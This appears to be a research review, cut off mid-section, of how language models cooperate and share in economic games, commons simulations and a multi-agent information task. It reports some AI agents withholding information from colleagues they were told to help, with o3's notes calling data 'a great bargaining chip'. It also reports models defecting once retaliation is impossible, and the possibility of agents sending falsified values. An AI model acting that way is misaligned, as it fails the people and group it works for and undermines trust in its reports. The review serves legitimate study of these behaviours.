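The cooperation rate is an average over ten games, although Affonso's charts label it as the rate in the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. In the other three, players split a restaurant bill, decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded, or draw on a pool of 100 units that collapses if they take more than 70 between them. The pool game most resembles the software firm's shared account, but its results can't be separated from the average.

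### Developer, size and opponents

Affonso concludes that the developer predicts a model's cooperation better than its size or generation does. Sorting the models of the three largest groups by size gives these ranges:

| Developer | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69.0–71.5% (4 models) | 39.3–39.8% (2) |
| OpenAI | 23.0–53.7% (3) | 1.5–50.3% (5) |
| Google | 35.7–56.2% (2) | 8.3–56.8% (4) |

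Anthropic's average cooperation is high partly because four of its six models are large, while most of OpenAI's and Google's are small. Anthropic's models are still clearly the most cooperative among large models. Among small models, knowing that Google or OpenAI developed a model helps very little in predicting how cooperative it is.

Model size is itself confounded with the choice of opponents. The small models played against each other and against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move). To save money, Affonso had the large models play only against the fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy.

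A model's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents, because most models reciprocate. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent had defected. Its opponents' previous moves were cooperative 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for opponents of the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus had responded the same way to Haiku's opponents, its overall rate would have been about 54 percent instead of 71.5. Haiku's own rate was 39.8 percent, so the difference in opponents could account for more than half of the gap between the two models. This correction is rough, because a model that cooperates also draws more cooperation from opponents that copy it. Differences in opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

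Cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models, from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 percent in 2.5 and 56.8 percent in 3. Both lines presumably became more useful to their users, so the changes that made them more useful did not consistently raise or lower cooperation.

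The larger models do not follow either trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7 percent of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0 percent and GPT-5.4 in 48.4 percent, while Google's rate dropped from 56.2 percent in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperation seems to fluctuate between releases more than it moves steadily in one direction. A firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50 to 94 percent of rounds. Affonso's warning that the new model would defect 33 times as often is a mistake, since the 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

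### When nobody can retaliate

In the tenth and last round, a player can defect without risk of punishment. A selfish player who knows this plans to defect in round ten, sees that cooperating in round nine can therefore earn nothing later, and reasons the same way back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1 percent in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. GPT-4.1's rate fell almost as sharply, from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's about halved, from 60.9 to 32.2 percent. Two models with similar overall rates can therefore act differently once cooperation no longer benefits them. A coding agent that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro might share a firm's account fairly until just before its contract ended, then drain it.

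Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that they may fail to apply backward induction. The centipede games in the same battery could help decide between these explanations. In these games, players take turns to stop or continue, and a player using backward induction would stop at once. If a model stops early there but cooperates to the end of a prisoner's dilemma, an inability to use backward induction is not a good explanation for its cooperation.

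### Whether sharing is one disposition

Affonso found that models' cooperation rates did not predict how hard they bargained. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. In games between models, demands averaged between 32 and 51 percent of the tokens, regardless of cooperation rates. Affonso infers that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in bargaining are independent. If so, sharing involves more than one disposition.

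The evidence for this is thin. Affonso illustrates the claim with a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time, but the only models with that rate are large Claude models, which played only against fixed strategies and did not take part in those games. Affonso gives no correlation, but reports elsewhere that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. That pattern fits a link between cooperation and modest demands, but a low demand can also reflect caution, because a player who demands too much gets nothing.

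*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides better evidence of a split. DeepSeek-V3 gave away an average of 49 percent of its endowment in 100 dictator games, but cooperated in only three of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. This may be because a dictator only has to be willing to give, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma may also want some confidence that the other player will cooperate. A model could be both generous and distrustful, and a test of sharing that used only one of these games would miss one of those traits.

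### Models trained to reason

Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, mainly so that they solve harder problems. If this training also made models less willing to share, it would have changed a disposition that nobody had targeted. Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, with and without reasoning, in 100 one-shot games of each type. In their public goods game, each of four players contributes everything or nothing, and the pot doubles.

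| Without → with reasoning | Dictator game, average share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperative choices per 100 | Public goods game, contributions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

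Every pair moved towards less sharing in every game. The researchers also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking from the pot without contributing. GPT-4o then cooperated less as the rounds went on, and groups with two of each ended below 50 percent cooperation.

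Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven identical agents play a longer version of the public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose which of two groups to join. In one group, members could afterwards spend tokens from a second endowment of 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

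Models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B). People in the experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 tokens for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest setting. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini justified giving nothing by saying it would "maximize my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability can hinder cooperation.

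### Whether reasoning is the cause

GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than reasoning training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within one model by having GPT-4o break the decision into steps before choosing. Its contributions in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one of its lists ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the drop may partly reflect instructions to act selfishly rather than the added reasoning.

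Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides a cleaner comparison because the same model can answer with extended thinking on or off. With thinking on, it gave about a fifth less in the dictator game but still cooperated almost every time in the other two games. Affonso also found little change in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 percent of rounds without thinking and 39.3 percent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent without it and 26.5 percent with it.

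These comparisons show what happens when a model reasons more before it answers, but not what reasoning training did to the model, since the training affects both modes. Comparing DeepSeek's R1 and V3 comes closer to isolating the effect of training because the company built both on the same base model. The two studies disagree about this pair. R1 shared less than V3 in all of Li and Shirado's games but cooperated slightly more in Affonso's (36.6 percent against 31.0 percent), mostly because it more often kept cooperating after its opponent had defected.

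More reasoning did not seem to make o3-mini steadily less generous. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised its reasoning setting from low to medium to high, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but the agents' earnings fell. At the high setting they earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that members of the sanctioning group would get if nobody contributed, rewarded or punished. Nearly a third of contributions at that setting were 5 tokens or fewer, and the agents punished each other almost as often as they rewarded each other. Budget limits allowed only one run at the high setting, so the pattern may be due to chance.

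Reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 played more selfishly than their predecessors in these games. It is still unclear whether reasoning training caused this. A better experiment would be to train a model to reason and compare its play in the same games with that of a compute-matched baseline.

### Whose points the model is spending

A selfish move in a game can be helpful if the model treats the prompt as a problem that its user wants solved. The model's job is then to maximise the player's score, and giving points away would be a mistake. The first comparison to look for is therefore with games in which the player's money clearly belongs to someone else.

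In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, either to divide the money in a dictator game or to advise the person dividing it. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1 percent as an adviser, but gave about 44 percent as the player in the same situation. Llama 4 Scout went from 1 percent as an adviser to 45 percent as the player. Other models changed much less. Phi 4 stayed near an even split in both roles, and Gemma 3 offered nothing in either.

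The apparent generosity of Mistral Small and Scout therefore depended on having no client, and an AI agent normally has one. In one of the prompts that Cook and colleagues print, by contrast, the user proposes to divide a pot "between us", which makes the user the recipient. A large gift there may be an attempt to please the user, much like sycophancy.

Cook and colleagues also fitted a standard economic model of how much players dislike inequality. For a dictator who gives away a share *p* of no more than half, the value of the choice is

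*v* = (1 − *p*) − α(1 − 2*p*),

where 1 − 2*p* is how much more the dictator ends up with than the recipient, and α is the dislike of that gap. Giving one more percentage point costs one point and narrows the gap by two, so it is worthwhile only if α is greater than ½. The researchers put the typical human value at about 0.42. Their estimates for eight of the models are between about 1.5 and 3.7, which favour an even split, while Llama 4 Maverick's is about 0.17. The size of the pot hardly affected the offers, as one would expect from a stable preference. But no single α can describe a model that gives away 1 percent as an adviser and 44 percent as a player.

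### Stated altruism and assigned personalities

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 models to rate their own altruism and then to make 51 choices each between a selfish and an altruistic option. The models rated themselves 77.5 out of 100 on average but chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time. Andric calls this gap overconfidence and finds it in three quarters of the models.

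The two percentages are not on the same scale, however. The 65.6 percent rate of altruistic choices depends on how demanding the choices were, and some were extreme, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it, and whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. In a pilot with a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. Milder dilemmas could have closed the gap without any change in the models.

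The correlation across models, which avoids this problem, was 0.36, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.04 to 0.66. Models that described themselves as more altruistic may have been slightly more altruistic than the others, or no more altruistic at all. The choices were also hypothetical, and the prompt told the model that it was advising a friend. Mistral Small and Scout changed so much when they became advisers that Andric may have measured what models recommend as good for a friend as much as their own tendency to give.

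Telling a model what personality to have can change its choices a great deal, though apparently not in every role. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of €40, either 20/20 or 32/8, and both get nothing if the other player rejects it. The researchers gave 17 open models personality descriptions at five levels, from someone who puts fairness first to someone who ruthlessly exploits others.

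Proposers made the fair offer 91 percent of the time when described as kindest and 17 percent when described as most ruthless. The researchers always offered responders €8, and responders accepted about 80 percent of the time however they were described. In their written justifications, though, responders mentioned fairness more or less to suit the assigned character. This mismatch between words and actions appeared only among responders.

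The proposers' choices are the relevant ones, since accepting €8 is not an act of sharing. A few sentences in the prompt moved those choices by 74 percentage points, so a developer who measures sharing under one system prompt learns little about how the model will act under another. The models may still have a disposition of their own, because a model told to play a selfish role may act generously outside it. A model that follows an instruction to be ruthless is also, in one sense, being helpful.

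### Changing the numbers and the language

Some changes affect cooperation without changing the decision itself. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, 10,000 times in all. The game was framed as a criminal interrogation, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by constants ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the best choice for a player who cares only about the penalties.

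Changing the scale changed every model's behaviour. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 to 91 percent of rounds depending on the scale, and GPT-5.4 Nano in 44 to 68 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less, from 37 to 45 percent. The models often moved in opposite directions, so an average over all five would hide most of the effect. Most of the large changes happened when the penalties were fractions.

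The effect of scale also varied by language. Within each model, it was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and in four of the five models it was largest in English. The templates may explain part of this variation. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe penalties but then tell the model to maximise its reward, so Han and colleagues treat the five languages as five different prompts.

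The strangest results came from adding a single line to the prompt, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini returned to the expected pattern, but Qwen and Grok stayed reversed. Han and colleagues do not know why. One possible explanation is that "cooperative", when used of a suspect under interrogation, can mean cooperating with the police, which in this game would mean betraying the other prisoner. That might explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why the line's effect on Claude changed with the size of the penalties.

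### What carries over between studies

Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, contributing 18.7 of its 20 tokens. In Affonso's games it cooperated in only 19.9 percent of rounds, and more often after its opponent had defected (22.2 percent) than after its opponent had cooperated (14.3 percent). Its generosity in one study therefore did not predict its cooperation in the other. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated far more in the interrogation game than GPT-5 Nano did in Affonso's games, but the prompts differed too much to tell how much of the gap comes from the change in model.

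Models differ in how much they cooperate, even under a fixed prompt. Han and colleagues found that the model, together with its particular response to each language, accounted for most of the variation in cooperation, more than the payoff scale did. GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 also differ in how they respond to a cooperative opponent (2 percent against 93), and that gap is far too large to be explained by noise or a different mix of opponents. However, the games do not support a single generosity score that predicts how a model will behave in a new game or with a user's money at stake.

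The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These rates are a poor guide to later models, because cooperation jumped by 20 points or more from one release to the next at both OpenAI and Google.

None of these studies tested whether the models that share more are also more honest or more helpful. Affonso's battery came close to allowing this comparison for honesty. In two of its 38 games, both of which Affonso classifies under risk, one player sends the other a message or signal before the other acts. Checking whether the messages were true would give each of the 25 models an honesty score in the same format as its cooperation score, removing one of the main obstacles to comparing the two.

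## Shared resources and shared information among groups of agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of how groups of language-model agents manage a shared resource such as a fishery, where the catch this month determines how many fish there are next month. In most economic games, players instead start each round with a fresh set of points. GovSim resembles the software firm's shared account more closely than most of those games do, because its agents draw on one stock over a long period and can discuss how much each should take.

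### A month at the lake

Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately names a catch, and all five catches come out of the lake at once. The agents then learn how much each one took and discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and no one can catch anything again. A run lasts at most twelve months.

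The most that the group can take without shrinking the stock is the largest *x* for which

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*,

where *h* is the stock at the start of the month. That is half the stock, so a full lake can supply 50 tons, or 10 for each agent.

Suppose four agents each take 10 tons and the fifth takes 20. They leave 40 tons, which grow to 80, and the sustainable catch drops to 8 tons each. If all five take 10 tons in the second month, they leave 30, which grow to 60. The same catch in the third month leaves 10 tons, which grow to 20, so in the fourth month the lake cannot supply the 50 tons they want. One agent's extra 10 tons in the first month has ended the fishery, even though every agent took the normal 10 tons afterwards.

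If every agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each agent ends up with 20 tons. Taking 10 tons a month for a year would have given each agent 120 tons.

### From the first results to the reproduction

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings with the same arithmetic: the lake, a pasture for sheep, and a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent. Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month or two. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

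Discussion helped the more successful models. When the researchers removed it, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent. Just over half of what the agents said was negotiation, mostly about limits on the catch. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject, though everyone had seen its catch.

The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The idea comes from universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same. The warning lengthened survival by four months on average.

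Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake scenario with three runs per model, and the same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 always lasted the full year and GPT-4o-mini always emptied the lake in the first month.

They also mixed these two models. A single GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month and then accepted a limit of 10 tons, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one run out of three, and with three it always collapsed immediately. The first discussion comes after the first harvest, which is too late if enough agents have already overfished.

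Newer models still fail at harder versions. One game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is a GovSim variant in which agents can die. Groups of at least five agents ended this game with an average of 1.4 survivors when they ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.2 on Mistral Large 3, all in thinking mode. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences between models mean little.

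### Greed or lack of foresight

Greed alone is a poor explanation for why agents empty a shared lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim without the discussions, reports that the prompt tells each agent to maximise its long-run harvest. An agent that cared only about its own fish would much prefer the 120 tons it could catch by preserving the lake to the 20 it would get by emptying it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) likewise interprets overuse by groups of agents as a self-defeating failure to coordinate.

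However, restraint benefits an agent only if the others show it too. An agent that expects the other four to take 20 tons each in the first month has little reason to leave its own 20 tons in the water. It might take them because it is pessimistic about the others, rather than because it is greedy or short-sighted.

Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats their explanation. Part of their evidence comes from four sets of 150 problems that the models answered outside the simulation. Across models, skill at predicting how the stock would change accounted for 69 percent of the variance in survival time. Skill at working out the sustainable limit accounted for 76 percent when the problem stated that everyone would harvest equally, and 82 percent when the model had to form its own belief about the others.

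The best predictor, at 92 percent, was how often a model chose a sustainable catch when it decided alone. But this score measures a choice rather than a skill, and that choice is very close to the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain. The other three scores probably rise with general ability, as many other things do, so these correlations cannot show that foresight in particular is the cause.

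The universalization hint is better evidence because the researchers compared the same models with and without it. The hint contains the sustainable limit, so the agent no longer has to calculate it. In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to harvesting the maximum of 120 tons per agent. If the model were trying to take as much as possible, the hint should not have changed its behavior so completely. But every run gave exactly the same total, which suggests that the model may simply have used the number in the prompt.

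Difficulty with the calculation cannot fully explain the failures at the lake either. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household trash, which agents had to make some sacrifice to remove before the house became unlivable. They describe the two tasks as mathematically equivalent. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama 3 models had failed at the lake, yet all three kept the house habitable for the full twelve months. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models were averse to losses, or had learned from human text that people take turns at chores. The models may also tend to name large numbers, which would lead them to take too many fish but remove enough trash.

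Telling agents how they regard each other can also change the result. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran GovSim with four models and added statements to the prompt about how far the agents liked, trusted or listened to one another. These statements did not make the arithmetic any easier. In groups of three, wholly positive relations produced clearly better results than wholly negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relation. In 11 of the 12, describing the relations as neutral produced worse results than not describing them.

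Models also don't always act on the consequences they can foresee. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining savings with probability *p*. If all six contribute their fair share of 20, each is certain to keep 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so contributing benefits the group only when *p* is above ½.

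Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, contributed 20.9 units when there was no chance of a catastrophe. In separate questions, Haiku and two other models mostly identified the strategy with the higher payoff and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

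A strong dislike of risk could explain payments at low risk but not at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues describe the near-constant contribution as a default. The original prompt never stated the player's goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, Haiku's payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 units. Some of the apparent generosity therefore probably came from how Haiku interpreted a prompt that stated no goal.

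Survival in GovSim is therefore weak evidence of willingness to share, since a selfish agent with good foresight would also preserve the lake, and for the reasons above, neither is collapse strong evidence of greed. To measure willingness on its own, a researcher needs a task in which the best action is obvious and helping others does not reduce the agent's own payoff.

### Information that costs nothing to send

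In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of one model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent has two tasks at a time. Each task requires four pieces of information, and other agents usually hold most of them.

A public directory lists which agents have each piece of information. On its turn, an agent can request any number of pieces, answer any number of requests and submit any finished tasks. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells all the agents to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

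Each completed task is worth $10,000 and counts towards the revenue of the agent that submits it. An agent that sends a piece to a colleague therefore helps the group without changing its own revenue. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to prefer sending or withholding it, while an agent that followed its instructions would always send it.

The best strategy is to request everything missing, answer every request and submit immediately. A task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this strategy completed 204, because copies of the pieces spread and some tasks became easier. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

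Without intervention, groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9 percent of the output ceiling, while groups of GPT-4.1-mini reached only 5.8 percent. OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9 percent, far less than the 50.4 percent reached by the less capable o3-mini. General capability hardly correlated with output across the eight models (*r* = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

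### Automating one side of the exchange

A group can fail because its agents don't send information or because they don't ask for it properly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time.

In the first condition, the system requests every missing piece from the agents that hold it. The agents only have to answer and submit their tasks, so the researchers treat a low score as a failure to cooperate. In the second, the system truthfully fulfils every request that an agent makes. Nobody can withhold anything, so a low score must come from poor requests or a failure to submit finished work. The scores below are percentages of the ceiling:

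| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness to send) | Fulfilment automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

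o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly opposite results. o3 does very well when the system answers requests for it and very badly when it has to answer them itself, while Flash answers well but requests badly. One general ability could not produce both patterns. This resembles a double dissociation, although it compares two existing models rather than two kinds of training, and it separates answering from asking rather than helpfulness from honesty.

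The agents' private notes support the view that o3 withheld information deliberately. Each agent wrote down its strategy every round, and the researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's notes and 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of o3's notes called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

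Another of o3's notes suggests that it misunderstood how sharing works. In it, o3 proposes waiting before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep a copy of whatever they send. The standard instructions printed in the paper describe transferring information without mentioning this, but an agent could find out by checking its own list after sending something. o3 may have withheld information partly because it thought it would lose what it sent, in which case its low score overstates its unwillingness to help when it has nothing to lose.

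### Why o3-mini did worse with automated requests

When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered 94.6 percent of requests, the second-highest rate of the eight models. Yet its output fell from 50.4 to 17.2 percent of the ceiling when the system made the requests automatically. If automation had only saved the agents work, their output should not have fallen.

Small failures to respond multiply when a task needs several pieces of information. With requests automated, o3-mini's response rate was 76.5 percent. A task needs four pieces, and an agent usually lacks nearly all of them. If each request has an independent chance *q* of an answer, all four pieces arrive with probability *q*⁴. That is 0.946⁴ ≈ 0.80 at a response rate of 94.6 percent and 0.765⁴ ≈ 0.34 at 76.5 percent.

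The agents also became worse at submitting finished work. When nothing was automated, they submitted 95.4 percent of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, but when requests were automated, they submitted only 60.7 percent. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.607 gives about 21 percent, not far from the measured 17.2 percent. The estimate is crude because it ignores second attempts and assumes that only one agent can supply each piece. Still, it shows that output could collapse even though the agents answered about three quarters of requests.

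The failure to submit cannot be withholding, since an agent that doesn't submit finished work helps nobody, including itself. Overload is a more likely explanation. Multiplying messages per task by the number of tasks gives roughly 450 messages per run with nothing automated and 820 with requests automated, so each agent had to handle nearly twice as much traffic in the same number of turns. o3-mini's notes also contain almost no bargaining or withholding (0.1 percent). The low score therefore probably reflects agents losing track of requests and tasks more than refusing to help.

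The paper's inconsistencies make this harder to settle. An appendix reports a 70.5 percent response rate for o3-mini in what appear to be the same runs, with the same average number of tasks and messages. If that figure is right, automation did not lower the response rate, and agents submitting finished work less often would have to explain more of the fall. The analysis of private notes lists 27.2 completed tasks per run for o3-mini, compared with 102.8 in the main results, so those notes may come from different runs.

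Yadav and colleagues also ran the task with 20 agents, which could have tested the overload explanation. But every response rate they report for those runs, even that of the program that always answers, is 85 percent of the 10-agent figure, to within rounding. A rescaling in the calculation is a more plausible reason than eight models all changing by the same proportion.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three inexpensive changes. The first was an explicit protocol, which told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The second was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent. The third hid the agents' standings, along with public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks completed, out of a possible 204:

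| Model | No change | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden standings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

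The researchers conclude that the protocol helps models that lack competence and the bonus helps models that lack willingness. o3 fits this best, since the bonus nearly tripled its output. But the bonus seems to have changed more than the agents' willingness to send. o3's response rate rose only from 60.1 to 68.6 percent, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6 to 77.4 percent. Perhaps the agents bargained less once sending earned a bonus, which left them more attention for their own tasks.

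GPT-5-mini fits this pattern less well. It reached 95.3 percent of the ceiling when the system fulfilled its requests, so it was clearly competent, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol tells agents to send information when asked, so it can correct a failure to cooperate as well as a failure to plan. The three remedies helped o3-mini by similar amounts, with overlapping margins of error. The bonus helped it least, which is further evidence that unwillingness was not its main problem.

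Hiding the standings doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, but only to 25 tasks. Yadav and colleagues think seeing other agents' revenues may have made the weaker models competitive. The gain could also have come from a shorter prompt with less to keep track of. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat worse without the standings, though its results varied too much between runs to be sure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any remedy.

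The most effective remedy therefore differed between models, as one would expect if low output had several causes. However, each remedy acts on more than one cause. A firm whose agents fail to pass on information could try the protocol first, since it costs nothing and raised the average for all eight models.

### Withholding information and falsifying it

This task could also measure honesty. An agent can change the value of a piece of information before sending it, and the prompt includes a warning that a task completed with an altered value earns half as much. The receiving agent bears that loss. The sender sees the true value in the prompt, so sending a false one is a lie unless the model copied it carelessly.

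An agent that receives a request can send the true value, send a false one or send nothing. Sending nothing is dishonest only if the agent also claims not to have the information. The task measures sharing only in a weak sense, because the sender loses nothing by sharing, like the chimpanzees that could feed a neighbour without giving up anything.

Yadav and colleagues do not report how often agents altered values in the main text or appendices. Their response rate counts only truthful answers, so a lie lowers it as much as no answer. They attribute the shortfall with automated requests to "withholding, delaying, or altering values" but do not give separate figures for each. Their search of the private notes had no category for falsifying information.

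It is therefore unknown whether the models that withheld information also lied. Claude Sonnet 4 truthfully answered about 94 percent of automated requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 96 percent, so few of their replies could have been lies. o3 truthfully answered 61.7 percent, and the rest could be silence, delay, false values or a mixture. The paper prints one example of an agent's prompt in which two colleagues have given different values, 71 and 66, for the same sales figure. It does not name the model, and the example may only illustrate the format.

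If the researchers kept their logs, they could count the altered values without a new experiment, because the environment already checks each value against the true one. If o3 often withheld information but almost never falsified it, it would have been honest even when it was unhelpful. If it did both, the two failures could share a cause. Either result would come from the same model in the same task, so a difference in test format could not explain it.

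*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) records false statements in a resource game. The game's 20 agents, all GPT-5-mini, produce goods and can attack their neighbours. Each agent announces whom it intends to attack, or that it will not attack, and the researchers record a false declaration if its next action is inconsistent with the announcement. This measure also counts agents that sincerely announce peace and then change their minds, although they have not lied. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what the agent planned when it made the announcement. The information task avoids this difficulty because the sender can see the true value when it sends a false one.

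## Tests that set honesty against helpfulness

In the information task of Yadav et al., an agent that sent a colleague a false sales figure would have been both dishonest and unhelpful. Most everyday questions also fail to separate honesty from helpfulness. A patient who asks how many tablets she can safely take in a day needs the true number, so a model that was only helpful and a model that was only honest would give the same answer. To find out which trait has more influence on a model's answers, researchers need cases in which a false statement would help or a true one would not.

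### A tour guide with one sentence

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, took such a test from psychology. The model plays a guide in a forest of edible mushrooms. A mushroom's tastiness is the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its pattern. A tourist who knows none of the scores is about to pick one of three mushrooms, and the guide can first state a score for one colour or pattern.

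Suppose that green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. The tourist can pick a green striped mushroom (+1), a red solid one (0) or a blue spotted one (−1). For simplicity, assume that the tourist believes the guide, counts any feature the guide doesn't mention as zero and picks the mushroom with the highest total.

Honesty scores +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the real tastiness of the mushroom that the tourist can be expected to pick. The guide's overall utility is

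*U* = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty,

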